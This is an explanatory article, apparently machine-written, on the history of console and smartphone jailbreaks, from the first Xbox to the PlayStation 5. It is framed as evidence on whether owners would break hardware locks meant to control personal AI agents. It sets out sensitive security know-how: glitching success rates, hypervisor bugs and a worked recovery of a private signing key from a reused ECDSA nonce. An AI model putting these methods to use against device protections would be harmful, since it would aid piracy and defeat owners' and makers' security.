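# Console and Smartphone Jailbreaking as Evidence on How Long Hardware Locks Hold Against Owners

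## What is a hardware lock, and when does it count as broken?

Makers of game consoles and smartphones build locks into their chips so that the devices run only approved software, and owners have been trying to break those locks for about twenty-five years. A supplier or a government could use the same kind of lock to control personal AI agents, which are AI systems that act for one individual over time. Would the owners of those agents break the locks, as many console and phone owners have?

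A hardware lock is a restriction built into a device's chips that lets the device run only software its maker has approved. A jailbreak breaks that lock so the owner can run other software. The earliest consoles had no lock. According to Prado's *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, the Atari 2600 of 1977 ran any cartridge that fitted. Nintendo's console of 1985 checked for a matching chip inside the cartridge, and Sony's first PlayStation, in 1994, checked for a signal on the disc that home CD burners could not reproduce. Neither machine examined the program itself, so anyone who got past the cartridge or disc check could run any program. Microsoft's first Xbox, in 2001, was one of the earliest major consoles to check the program itself.

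Makers lock their devices mostly for money. They sell consoles at a loss and make it up on games. According to a 2002 estimate, Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each Xbox and had to sell about twenty games to recover it. Owners break the locks for more varied reasons. Some want free games, and others want homebrew (software that hobbyists write without the maker's approval). MIT's *case study* of iPhone security mentions people who wanted to customize their phones and add features.

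### The owner as adversary

A hardware lock protects a device's maker from its owner, unlike most computer security, which protects the owner from strangers. Security researchers call this the "man-at-the-end" scenario. Collberg defines it in *Engineering Code Obfuscation* as one where the user is a potential adversary who has physical access to the device and stands to gain by extracting or altering something inside it.

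The owner has no deadline and can open the case, attach probes to the wiring, swap a component for one that imitates it, and buy another console if the first one dies. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on the design of Microsoft's Xbox One, concluded that the console could not trust any data from its flash storage, hard drive or even working memory. That left only the processor chip to trust. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports a talk Chen gave at another conference, explains that the designers trusted the chip because its 28-nanometre circuits are so small that altering them costs more than any player would gain.

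Microsoft's target was also economic. It wanted modifying a console to play pirated games to cost more than ten games, or about $600. It did not expect to keep out a laboratory with the semiconductor industry's own tools, and 3mdeb describes one group that bought several consoles and scraped away the processor layer by layer to map its circuits. Because the $600 is a cost per owner, the target holds only where each device needs its own work. If one researcher spends a year finding a flaw and then publishes a program that exploits it, the next owner pays almost nothing.

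### One start-up, layer by layer

A chip can check whether the device's maker signed a program, but not whether the program is good or bad. To sign a program, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the code, called a hash, and transforms it with a private key that never leaves the company. The device computes the hash of the code it has loaded and uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits that hash. Changing even one bit of the program changes the hash, so the check fails. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still cannot sign programs.

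When a player presses the power button on an Xbox 360, which Microsoft released in 2005, the processor first runs its boot ROM, 32 kilobytes of code that the factory fixed in the silicon. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself. The boot ROM fetches a second program from flash storage, decrypts it and checks Microsoft's signature on it. If the check fails, the console stops and flashes red lights.

The second program compares its own version number with a set of anti-rollback fuses, one-way switches in the chip that stop a device from returning to older, weaker firmware (the maker's system software, which updates replace). It then sets up most of the hardware and verifies the next stage. That stage unpacks the hypervisor and the kernel and compares the number of installed updates with another row of fuses. Each update burns some of the fuses in that row, and the console has enough for about eighty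 updates.

The checks continue while the machine is running. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls what every program may do. The hypervisor is a layer beneath it that limits what even the kernel may do. When the player starts a game, the kernel copies the game's code into memory. The hypervisor checks Microsoft's signature on the code and lets the processor execute it only if the signature is valid.

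Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a shorter version, in which the boot ROM holds Apple's public key and checks a program called iBoot, and iBoot checks the kernel. In both designs, each layer checks the layer it loads, but nothing checks the boot ROM. An attacker who controls the boot ROM stage therefore controls everything that follows, while one who takes over a game can do only what the kernel and hypervisor allow a game to do.

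Another limit is that a signature shows who wrote a program but not that the program is free of mistakes. This accounts for a large share of the record.

### Three kinds of break

**Software flaws** are mistakes in signed code above the boot ROM. A typical one is the "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, so an attacker can fill that memory with something else. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, reports two use-after-free flaws in Sony's PlayStation 5. One flaw is rarely enough. Prado explains that attackers on the PlayStation 4 used one flaw to take over the web browser and a second to get from the browser into the kernel. A hypervisor can add a third step. SecurityDog (2026), in *PS5 Firmware 14.10 zeigt Debug Settings, was heißt das für GTA 6?*, relays a developer's suspicion that copying game files off a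 PlayStation 5 with recent firmware now also requires a hypervisor flaw.

The maker can fix a software flaw with an update, but the fix reaches only the devices that install it. Hobbyists therefore usually advise keeping the console offline and refusing updates. Once the owner updates, anti-rollback fuses can permanently block a return to the older software.

**Boot ROM flaws** are mistakes in code permanently built into a chip at the factory. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed one in the Nvidia chip inside Nintendo's Switch. The boot ROM's USB recovery mode accepted more data than it had room for, and the excess could redirect the processor before any signature check. Nintendo could not patch the consoles it had already sold, and could remove the flaw only through a hardware revision, a later production run with a corrected chip. Some boot ROMs can be patched in a limited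 way. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) notes that Nvidia's next chip, the Tegra X2, can apply small boot ROM patches from fuse storage.

**Fault injection**, or glitching, means disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset signal so that the chip skips or garbles an instruction. It works even if the code has no mistakes. Digital circuits work in time with a clock, and each result has to settle before the next tick stores it. A brief drop in voltage slows the circuit, so the next tick comes before the result has settled and the chip stores a wrong value. If that happens just as the processor is about to branch to "signature invalid, stop", it may carry on as though the signature were valid.

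The equipment can be cheap. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, prices tools for voltage and clock glitching at $50 to $600, for electromagnetic pulses at $4,000 to more than $10,000, and for lasers at $500 to more than $50,000. It lists success rates of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100% for lasers. Those rates come from separate experiments on different chips, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

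A success rate of 1.4% per attempt means poor protection, because the owner can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1.4%, two hundred attempts give about 94%. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch with a 1% success rate at hundreds of tries a second beats one with a 10% success rate at three tries a second. They used inexpensive equipment to defeat the start-up security of the Tegra X2, a chip found in Tesla and Mercedes cars, about twenty years after smartcard makers had begun hardening their products against the same kind of attack. Nvidia confirmed the result and told them that its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

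A published glitching method does not spread the way a program does, because someone has to open each device and usually solder something to it. But a glitch in one laboratory can lead to a break that needs no glitching. Researchers first read out the Switch's secret boot ROM by glitching the chip, and Bittner and colleagues describe how the recovered code then exposed a bug that let unapproved software run.

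### The rungs of a break

"Broken" can mean at least five things, and news reports tend to use one word for all of them.

The weakest form of break is a laboratory demonstration, in which someone shows that the lock can fail but nobody else can use the method yet. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* describes how the researcher Markus Gaasedelen used two successive voltage glitches to take control of the Xbox One's boot ROM, more than a decade after the console's release. A demonstration can also be less substantial, like the twelve-second video a developer posted in October 2026 of a PlayStation 5 on firmware 14.10 showing a menu that Sony reserves for development machines. Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, called it an apparent kernel exploit. The developer kept the method private, so owners could not use it to unlock their consoles.

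The next level is a leaked key, and its effect depends on which key gets out. After researchers found an error in the way Sony signed software for the PlayStation 3, George Hotz published the signing key, and anyone could then produce programs that those consoles accepted as Sony's own. Each Xbox 360 also has its own unique key, and extracting it opens only that console.

The next level is a public tool. A tool for old firmware helps owners who have not updated. Byepervisor, for example, works only on PlayStation 5 firmware versions 1 and 2. A tool for current firmware helps nearly everyone who owns the device, including those who have kept it updated. The highest level is use by ordinary owners, which also requires that the method be easy and that people want what it offers enough to accept the drawbacks.

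The order is not strict. The PlayStation 3 key, for example, did more for owners than many public tools have. Some events do not reach any rung. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reports that a hacker had code running on firmware 14.20 within hours of its release by Sony on 21 October 2026, but only at the level of an ordinary application, with the kernel still intact.

### Survival time and firmware lag

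Survival time is the time from a product's release to a specified kind of break. The number means very little unless the kind of break is specified, as the Xbox 360 shows.

Microsoft began selling the Xbox 360 on 22 November 2005. Six months later, a hobbyist published altered firmware for its disc drive that made the console accept copied games. The copies still carried Microsoft's signature, so no unapproved software ran and this was not a jailbreak. In February 2007, fifteen months after launch, an anonymous hacker published a hypervisor flaw that did let unapproved code run, but Microsoft had patched it the month before. A more convenient method followed in November 2009, again just after an update had blocked it. The first method that worked on any firmware version, the reset glitch, appeared in August 2011. Prado credits it to two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros.

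The Xbox 360's lock lasted one year and three months if a public method for old firmware counts as breaking it, or five years and nine months if the method has to work on current firmware. Even the later method was beyond what a typical player could do, since the glitch required soldering a chip to the circuit board.

Writers on consoles use different rungs as the threshold for "broken", often without saying so. Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked the Xbox One or PlayStation 4 in nearly six years, and by "cracking" meant enabling piracy or cheating. Parreno wrote in September 2026 that the PlayStation 5 "might finally be getting jailbroken, six years after launch", although public exploits for its older firmware already existed. The upper rungs matter most for the question about AI agents, because a person whose agent runs on a locked chip needs a method that works on that chip with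 its current firmware, at a price they can afford.

Because so many breaks arrive for firmware that the maker has just replaced, a second useful measure is firmware lag, which is how far the newest jailbreakable firmware trails the newest release. A lag of two years leaves most owners locked in, but a lag of two weeks does not, because devices sit in warehouses and people put off updates. Hackers released a PlayStation 5 jailbreak called Relapse at the end of September 2026. It worked on versions up to 13.60 but failed on 14.00, which was about two weeks old. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that most of the consoles then in shops still had vulnerable firmware.

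The lag then grew. On 20 October, according to SecurityDog, the known public jailbreaks still went no higher than firmware 13.60, and Sony released 14.20 the next day. By 3 December Sony had issued its fourth update in six weeks, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). An owner who stays on 13.60 keeps the jailbreak but risks losing access to new games, which usually come with a mandatory update.

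## How did the consoles of the 2000s fall?

Between 2001 and 2006, Microsoft and Sony released three consoles that checked a program's signature before running it: the first Xbox, the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3. Hackers broke all three. A student read the first Xbox's secret key a little over three months after launch. Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3 stayed secret for four years, and the Xbox 360 went almost six years before anyone published a method that worked on every firmware version.

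### The first Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox in November 2001. The company had little time to develop the console and built it largely from ordinary PC parts, including an Intel processor. To hobbyists, it therefore looked like a cheap PC sold below cost. According to RET2's *JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox 2023* (2023), people immediately tried to run homebrew and other operating systems on it.

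The Xbox's boot ROM was only 512 bytes long and contained a secret key for decrypting the next piece of start-up software. The ROM would have been safest inside the processor, but a customized processor would have cost much more, so Microsoft put it in a neighbouring chip that Nvidia was already making for the console. Each time the console started, the ROM's code, including the key, therefore travelled unencrypted across the circuit board to the processor. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) reports that a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers believed nobody could tap such a fast connection.

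Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, first copied the Xbox's flash memory, which contained what looked like the start-up code. But its decryption routine turned the rest of the memory into noise, and the console still started after Huang erased the code. The real code had to be somewhere else, and he captured it by tapping the bus that carried it on its way to the processor. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) took the code in flash for a clever decoy. Steil, who worked on putting Linux on the Xbox, says instead that Microsoft's build tools had included an old version of the boot ROM by accident, and that apparently nobody checked the result before the consoles shipped.

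Huang considered several ways of reaching the real code. Cutting open the Nvidia chip would have required an electron microscope, and tapping the memory would have meant attaching probes to at least 128 data lines. The connection between the two chips had only ten signals, and Microsoft had printed labels beside some of them. Commercial analysers for this kind of connection cost more than $25,000. Huang designed a small circuit board, soldered it onto the wiring and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip left over from thesis work. The design took three weeks of spare time and cost about $50 a board.

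Huang's diary, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, dates the tap to late February 2002. The MIT paper followed on 26 May, after some months of legal discussion that ended with what Huang called a "grudging thumbs up" from Microsoft. Microsoft had reason to worry, because every Xbox contained the same key and one student's recording was enough to expose them all.

The console had to contain a secret because this step used symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Huang recommended a public-key signature instead, so that someone tapping the wires could read Microsoft's code but not produce a version the console would accept. Microsoft used public-key signatures for games, but the code for checking them would not fit into the 512-byte boot ROM, and a bigger ROM cost more.

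Microsoft also got the integrity check wrong. After decrypting the next program, the boot ROM compared only the last four bytes with an expected value. This can work with a cipher in which one changed byte garbles everything after it, and Steil says the older boot ROM used such a cipher. The final version used RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker could rewrite almost the whole program and still pass the check by leaving the last four bytes unchanged.

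Companies were soon selling modchips, small add-on chips that supply altered start-up software. The first ones required 31 soldered wires. Later ones needed nine because they used a connection that Microsoft's factory relied on to start consoles whose memory was still empty. Some needed no soldering.

Many Linux developers did not want to distribute Microsoft's secret key with their software, so they looked for a method that did not need it. A hacker known as visor found one in the step that was supposed to halt the console after a failed check. Microsoft had designed that step for an AMD processor, then switched to Intel late in development. The Intel chip kept running where an AMD chip would have stopped with an error, so the console did not halt and visor could choose what it ran next.

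Microsoft responded by throwing away thousands of finished Nvidia chips and having new ones made with a different key and an additional integrity check. Steil's group read the new boot ROM two weeks after the revised consoles appeared, using a compatibility feature from 1980s PCs that made the processor start at the wrong address. The new check was also faulty because Microsoft had built it on a small cipher called TEA, which a standard cryptography textbook warned against using for this purpose. Visor's method still worked, because Microsoft had ordered the new chips before anyone discovered it. The company decided that a second replacement would cost too much.

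In January 2003 Steil's group finished the first version of a method that left the start-up code alone. Several Xbox games loaded saved games without checking the length of items such as the player's name, so an overlong item in an altered file could overflow the memory set aside for it and run the attacker's code. Xbox games ran with the same privileges as the kernel, probably for speed, so a flaw in one game was enough to take control of the whole console. The group told Microsoft and offered to help fix the flaws quietly if it would allow Linux. Microsoft did not respond, and the group released the method to owners in July.

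The group then made the jailbreak untethered, meaning that it survives a restart without outside help. The console's menu program verified all of its data files except two fonts, and the code that read fonts had a bug. Microsoft fixed the menu program, but hackers copied the old version back. When Microsoft blocked the old version, the hackers switched to a second program with the same bug. Microsoft blocked that one too, but a third program also had the bug. Online games ran this third program every time they started, so blocking it would have broken the games.

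The Xbox's security failed in its design, key handling and implementation. Its designers wrongly assumed that nobody could tap the connection, and they put the same secret key in every console. The integrity checks were useless, and some games were carelessly written. Breaking one part of the system also helped hackers break others. The saved-game method did not use the secret key, but hackers had found the weak games by studying them on consoles whose start-up they had already broken. Steil lists five weaknesses behind the font jailbreak and says that fixing any one of them would have prevented it.

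Nintendo's Wii, released in 2006, was also vulnerable through saved games, one of which gave the hero's horse an overlong name. Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) dates the first Wii hack to one month after the console's release. Sony's handheld PSP, released in 2004, checked signatures on both its start-up code and its programs, but the same paper lists it as hacked after only two months.

### The Xbox 360

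Microsoft corrected most of these mistakes in the Xbox 360, which it released in November 2005. IBM designed the processor and agreed to share the design, so Microsoft could put the boot ROM and keys inside it. The processor encrypted program code before writing it to memory, which made a tap like Huang's far less useful. Only a small hypervisor ran with full privileges, and it supervised both the games and the kernel.

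The disc drive's copy protection was the first part of the Xbox 360's security to fail. In May 2006, a hobbyist known as commodore4eva released altered drive firmware that let the console play copied games. Microsoft had left the copy check to the drive manufacturers, who adapted their standard firmware to perform it, and the hypervisor had no independent way to check whether a disc was genuine. Owners installed the altered firmware through a hidden maintenance mode. Manufacturers gradually closed such openings, and on some later drives owners had to drill into a chip to gain access. Microsoft had also wrongly assumed that a part from an outside supplier would protect the games as well as the processor protected the code.

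Microsoft introduced the flaw behind the first Xbox 360 jailbreak in an update on 31 October 2006, almost a year after the console's launch. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) gives the dates. The hacker had unapproved code running at the hypervisor's level by 16 November and demonstrated it in public on 30 December. Microsoft received the full details on 3 January 2007 and released a patch six days later. The hacker published everything on 28 February. Consoles with older firmware had never had the flaw, so in the ten weeks between the update and the patch, the consoles with the newest firmware had the weakest lock.

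The Xbox 360 fell to a small programming mistake in its hypervisor. When a program needed something from the hypervisor, it sent a 64-bit number identifying the service it wanted. The hypervisor checked that the lower 32 bits were within the permitted range, but then used all 64 bits to look up the service. The upper bits of an address also determined whether the processor treated that memory as encrypted and protected. By setting those bits, an attacker could make the hypervisor look for its instructions in unprotected memory, where the attacker had already put different ones. Attackers gained access to that memory through a 2005 game based on *King Kong*, which loaded small graphics programs from its disc without checking who had written them.

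The patch protected updated consoles, so hackers looked for ways to put the flawed kernel back. DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012), in *Modern Game Console Exploitation*, describe one that relied on timing. During start-up the console compared a 16-byte hash with the correct value, and a match took about 2,200 microseconds longer than a mismatch. Such a comparison usually goes byte by byte and stops at the first difference, so its duration shows how many bytes are right. An attacker can then work out one byte at a time, which takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas guessing all 16 bytes together could take 2^128.

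The more convenient method of 2009 replaced the *King Kong* disc with a debugging connection that Microsoft had left briefly active during start-up, but it still depended on the 2006 flaw. Microsoft eventually changed the start-up code so that it would not load the two flawed kernel versions. By then hackers had been using the flaw for nearly three years, although it had been in the current firmware for only ten weeks.

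After that, hackers had no software flaw left to use. In Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli writes that the hypervisor was small enough to search for mistakes and that newer versions apparently had none that would help. But Felix Domke, who had worked on the earlier Xbox 360 hacks, had pointed out that Microsoft had not designed the console to withstand glitching. DeBusschere and McCambridge say that most of the hacking community thought a glitch would be too difficult or expensive, until GliGli became desperate enough to try one.

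GliGli and Tiros attacked a hash comparison in the Xbox 360's start-up code. They slowed the processor down and sent it a reset pulse too short to restart it. The pulse disturbed the comparison so that two different hashes counted as a match, and the console then loaded altered software. Each try worked about 25% of the time, so the hackers made the console restart itself until one succeeded. At that rate, eight tries are enough about 90% of the time. Starting up could take a few minutes. Hackaday's *Run Unsigned Code on Any Xbox* (29 August 2011) reported that the method worked on every Xbox 360, including the slim models on which the 2009 method had failed.

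Microsoft could not patch this because the comparison contained no mistake. It could have changed the start-up code around the comparison and used anti-rollback fuses to force owners onto the new version, but on the slim consoles, the stage that GliGli and Tiros attacked did not check those fuses. An owner could therefore always go back to an old copy with a valid Microsoft signature.

An update made the older consoles harder to glitch. For almost six years afterward, the only option was a slower, less reliable version of the method, according to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*. Hobbyists later made it reliable again. The most widely used version today needs no modchip, because the console's own power-management chip sends the pulse that causes the glitch. Only later hardware revisions fixed the vulnerability, according to *Breaking the console*.

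The 2007 flaw was an implementation bug, and Microsoft patched it in six days. The glitch broke the design's assumption that the processor would carry out its instructions correctly even while the owner interfered with its wiring, and an update cannot make that assumption true. Microsoft had handled its keys well, though, since its private signing key never leaked and each console had its own key.

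### The PlayStation 3

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 and let owners install Linux on it through a menu option called "Other OS". Linux ran above Sony's hypervisor, which blocked it from using some of the hardware. This partial freedom may be one reason nobody broke the console's security for more than three years.

Sony began to withdraw the option to run Linux in September 2009, when it released a slimmer model without that feature. Four months later George Hotz, already known for hacking the iPhone, announced a way into the hypervisor on an older console. A program running under Linux had to request memory access from the hypervisor, which cancelled the access when the program had finished with it. Hotz had Linux request many of these permissions and then give them up while he used a glitch to disturb the memory connection. Some of the cancellations failed, and the leftover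 permissions let him read and change memory that should have been off limits and copy out the hypervisor's code.

This was a laboratory demonstration and did not give other owners a working jailbreak. In April 2010, Sony removed "Other OS" from the older consoles as well, with firmware 3.21. Owners could refuse the update and keep Linux, but they lost all online features.

The first tool for ordinary owners was PSJailbreak, a USB dongle released in August 2010, three years and nine months after launch, for $100 to $130. It exploited an implementation bug in the code that handles USB devices. When someone plugs in a device, the console reads how much descriptive data the device will send and sets aside that much memory. PSJailbreak reported one size at first and another when the data arrived, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory until the console ran the dongle's code. This code took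 over the kernel but not the hypervisor. Owners could play copied games and run homebrew, though not Linux at first. Hobbyists soon figured out how the dongle worked and adapted its code to other devices, so people no longer needed to buy one.

The group fail0verflow built on both of these breaks. It presented its results at a hacker congress in December 2010, although DeBusschere and McCambridge date them to 7 January 2011. One of the flaws it found was a design mistake. Sony's console decrypted programs in an isolated part of the processor, where even the kernel could not see the keys. But this part never checked whether the kernel sending it commands was still Sony's, so anyone who controlled the kernel could use it to decrypt whatever they liked without learning the keys.

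The group's other discovery was in the signatures themselves.

### The number Sony used twice

Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a standard method called ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. Each signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. To make one, the signer starts with the program's hash *z* and the private key *d*, and picks a random number *k*, which must stay secret. The signer derives *r* from *k* and then calculates

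*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*)/*k* mod *n*

Here *n* is a fixed public number, and "mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts.

Anyone who has the program and its signature knows *z*, *r*, *s* and *n*, but not *k* or *d*. One signature gives them one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to find the key. A second signature adds an equation but also another unknown, because the signer is supposed to pick a new *k* each time. If the signer reuses *k*, the two equations have only two unknowns, and ordinary algebra solves them.

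Sony had used the same *k* in every signature. This was not hard to spot, because *r* depends only on *k*, so every signature had the same *r* too.

Small numbers show how little work the rest takes. Suppose that *n* is 23, where the real one has dozens of digits. Sony signs two programs, with hashes *z*₁ = 3 and *z*₂ = 9. Both signatures have *r* = 7, and the other halves are *s*₁ = 16 and *s*₂ = 8. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key, because *r*·*d* is the same in both:

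*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) = (3 − 9)/(16 − 8) = −6/8 mod 23

In arithmetic mod 23, −6 is the same as 17. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. So *k* is 17 × 3 = 51, which leaves 5. With *k* known, the first equation gives the private key:

*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁)/*r* = (16 × 5 − 3)/7 = 77/7 = 11

Whoever did this can sign programs as Sony. For a new program with a hash of 4, *s* = (4 + 7 × 11)/5 mod 23 = 7. A console would accept the signature (7, 7) as genuine because Sony would have produced the same signature with the same *k*.

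ECDSA itself was sound, and unlike Microsoft with the first Xbox, Sony had not stored its secret key in the console. The mistake was an implementation bug on Sony's own computers. It became a failure of key handling because each signature Sony sent out carried information about the key, and any two were enough to recover it. An owner who had the signatures and noticed that they repeated a value could find the key without opening the console or glitching anything.

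Hotz soon published the signing key, and Sony sued. By then no update could undo the damage, because a console accepts any signature that matches the public key it contains, whoever made it. Sony could start picking a new *k* for each signature, but it could not recall the signatures on the discs and updates it had already released, or remove the key from the internet.

The remaining option was to make consoles reject the old key. *Breaking the console* explains that the key was embedded at the root of the PlayStation 3's chain of trust, where Sony could not easily revoke it. The games that people already owned also carried Sony's old signatures, so a console that refused any program with an old signature would have refused those games too. Sony could have made a list of old programs to exempt, but the list would have protected only the consoles that installed it.

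The PlayStation 3 also had no anti-rollback fuses. DeBusschere and McCambridge wrote in March 2012 that Sony had made its latest firmware harder to exploit by obscuring how it worked. But every PlayStation 3 sold up to the end of 2011 was still vulnerable, and owners could downgrade from most of the newer firmware versions to one that hackers had already broken.

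## How have the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5 and Switch held up?

Sony released the PlayStation 4 in November 2013 and the PlayStation 5 in November 2020, and Nintendo released the first Switch in March 2017. None of the three repeated the PlayStation 3's signing mistake, so hackers had to get around the signature checks instead of forging signatures. They found a flaw in the Switch's boot ROM after thirteen months, and Nintendo could not fix it on the consoles it had already sold. Hackers have broken into the PlayStations mostly through flaws in software that Sony can update, and each flaw worked only on consoles with old enough firmware.

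### The Switch's boot ROM

Nintendo built the Switch around the Tegra X1, a processor that Nvidia already sold for other devices. The chip had a flaw in its USB recovery mode, which lets a factory or repair shop load software when a device will not start. The boot ROM did not check the length stated in each request, so a request with too large a length overwrote the address where the processor would continue running code.

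Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The overlong saved games on the first Xbox and the PSJailbreak dongle on the PlayStation 3 exploited the same kind of mistake in software later in the chain of trust, whereas the overflow on the Switch occurred before the first signature check.

Kate Temkin, who named the exploit Fusée Gelée, had warned the companies and planned to publish in June 2018. Someone leaked the flaw on 23 April, and Temkin released the details that day. The group fail0verflow, which had worked on the PlayStation 3, had found the same flaw independently and also released the details that day. Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by then.

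No update could fix the flaw in those consoles. The jailbreak did not persist after a full shutdown, so owners had to connect a computer, phone or small dongle each time they turned the console back on. They could still install every update Nintendo released. Hobbyists had to adapt their tools to each new firmware version but did not need to find a new flaw.

Nintendo fixed the flaw in two steps. The Tegra X1's boot ROM can read a few small corrections from fuses, but only the factory can burn those fuses. From mid-2018 Nintendo shipped consoles with a correction for the flaw, and owners learned to tell patched consoles from unpatched ones by serial number. In August 2019 Nintendo switched to a revised chip whose boot ROM didn't have the flaw.

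The revised consoles stayed locked for less than a year. In 2020 a group called Team Xecuter began selling modchips that glitch the processor's power supply during start-up, so that the console accepts software it should reject. The modchips worked on both the corrected consoles of 2018 and those with the new chip. By 2023 hobbyists had published similar modchip software for a circuit board that cost a few dollars.

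An update cannot remove this weakness either, but Nintendo's revision made the lock harder to break. Each owner now had to open the console and solder to very small components, or pay someone to do it, whereas the owner of an early Switch needed only a cable.

### From the browser to the kernel on the PlayStation 4

PlayStation 4 jailbreaks usually combined a flaw in the web browser with one in the kernel. *This is for the Pwners*, the security company Synacktiv's account of one browser attack, explains that the browser ran in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The browser was still easy to attack because it used WebKit, the same open-source engine as Apple's Safari, without the defences that Apple had added on the iPhone. Hackers could also reuse WebKit flaws that security researchers had found for other reasons, and one of these worked on PlayStation 4 firmware up to 6.72.

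The kernel was harder to study because Sony did not publish it. fail0verflow's *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* describes how the group copied the kernel of firmware 1.01 by intercepting an internal connection in the console. Sony had accidentally left the kernel's function names in that version, which made the code much easier to read.

The group found a type confusion in the kernel. One part of the kernel stored an object as one type, and an attacker could make another part treat it as a type with a different layout, so writing to one field changed something else. The group turned this into a use-after-free, which let it take over the kernel from the browser. The Chinese security company Chaitin Tech found the same flaw. Sony fixed it in firmware 4.06 by adding one condition to a check.

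fail0verflow published its account in 2017, after the fix, and another hacker released a working version for firmware 4.05 that December. This was four years after the console's launch. So when Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked the PlayStation 4, owners with old firmware had been running unapproved software for more than a year.

Later jailbreaks followed the same pattern but used different entry points. In December 2021, hackers released one for PlayStation 4 firmware 9.00 that used a USB stick to attack the kernel. Lara (2021), in *Latest PS4 Jailbreak Method May Eventually Lead to PS5 Jailbreak*, noted that it did not let owners install altered firmware, which they could do on the PlayStation 3. The start-up checks remained intact, so the jailbreak lasted only until the next restart.

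In 2024 a method called PPPwn did not need the browser. According to the security blog ironPeak, it reached the kernel directly over a network cable, through old connection-protocol code that nobody had hardened against attack. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the underlying flaw under 2006.

The PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5 kernels both derive from FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Sony therefore inherited a large body of publicly readable code, along with some of its flaws. A flaw in one console often exists in the other.

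### A hypervisor above the kernel's reach

Controlling the kernel gives an attacker less power on the PlayStation 5 than on the PlayStation 4. On the PlayStation 4, an attacker who controlled the kernel could rewrite the code that checked signatures. The PlayStation 5 has a hypervisor that makes the kernel's code execute-only, meaning the processor can run it but nobody can read or change it. An attacker with a kernel flaw can still alter the kernel's data, which is enough to run a good deal of homebrew. *PS5* (2024), a post on the console-hacking site Wololo, calls a hypervisor break essential to getting full control.

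A hacker known as SpecterDev released Byepervisor, which exploits two independent flaws in the hypervisor, either of which is enough to defeat it. Sony moved the hypervisor out of the kernel in the 3.xx firmware, and hackers then needed different flaws.

### Firmware lag since 2022

One simple measure of firmware lag is the number of days between Sony replacing the newest firmware a jailbreak covers and hackers publishing the jailbreak. An owner who installs updates promptly has been out of the jailbreak's reach for at least that long. The table gives this lag for the main public PlayStation 5 jailbreaks.

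| Public break | Date | Newest firmware covered | Released | Replaced | Firmware lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kernel exploit | October 2022 | 4.03 | October 2021 | December 2021 | about 10 months |
| Byepervisor (hypervisor) | October 2024 | 2.xx | early 2021 | April 2021 | about 3½ years |
| Lapse (kernel flaw only) | May 2025 | 10.01 | autumn 2024 | autumn 2024 | about half a year |
| Exploit for 12.70 | spring 2026 | 12.70 | 12 February 2026 | 17 March 2026 | under 3 months |
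| Relapse | 29 September 2026 | 13.60 | 23 July 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 13 days |

SpecterDev published the first PlayStation 5 kernel exploit almost two years after the console's launch. *Released! PS5 Kernel exploit + Webkit vulnerability for Firmware 4.03* (2022) explains that newer firmware was safe because Sony had fixed the browser flaw that the exploit needed to get started. Neowin's *The PlayStation 5 has been jailbroken but the exploit is quite limited* reported that it worked only about 30% of the time, which mattered little because users could try again. Hackers soon extended it to firmware 4.50. The age of the firmware was a bigger limitation than the success rate, since few people still had a version that Sony had replaced ten months earlier.

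The table makes Lapse look more effective than it was at first. The flaw was in the kernels of both PlayStations, up to firmware 12.02 on the PlayStation 4 and 10.01 on the PlayStation 5. But according to *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released*, the first version ran only on PlayStation 4 firmware 8.0x. On newer firmware, hackers could not reach the flaw because they had no practical public way to get code running. Sony had already fixed it in PlayStation 5 firmware 10.20. That fix was out by the beginning of 2025, when the later 10.60 was made, according to the version code in De Meo's *PlayStation 5 System Software Update 25.01-10.60.00 Starts Rolling Out Today*.

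Some jailbreaks required owning a particular game. At the end of 2025, hackers announced one that used the PlayStation 4 disc of *Star Wars: Racer Revenge* and was supposed to work on the 12.0 firmware series. GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 and PS4 jailbreak exploits trigger a 1,000 percent surge* reported copies selling for up to $300. A later GamesRadar+ article, *Breakthrough PS5 jailbreak that sent Star Wars*, warned that the method might not work after all. Even when a method of this kind works, the number of discs limits how many owners can use it.

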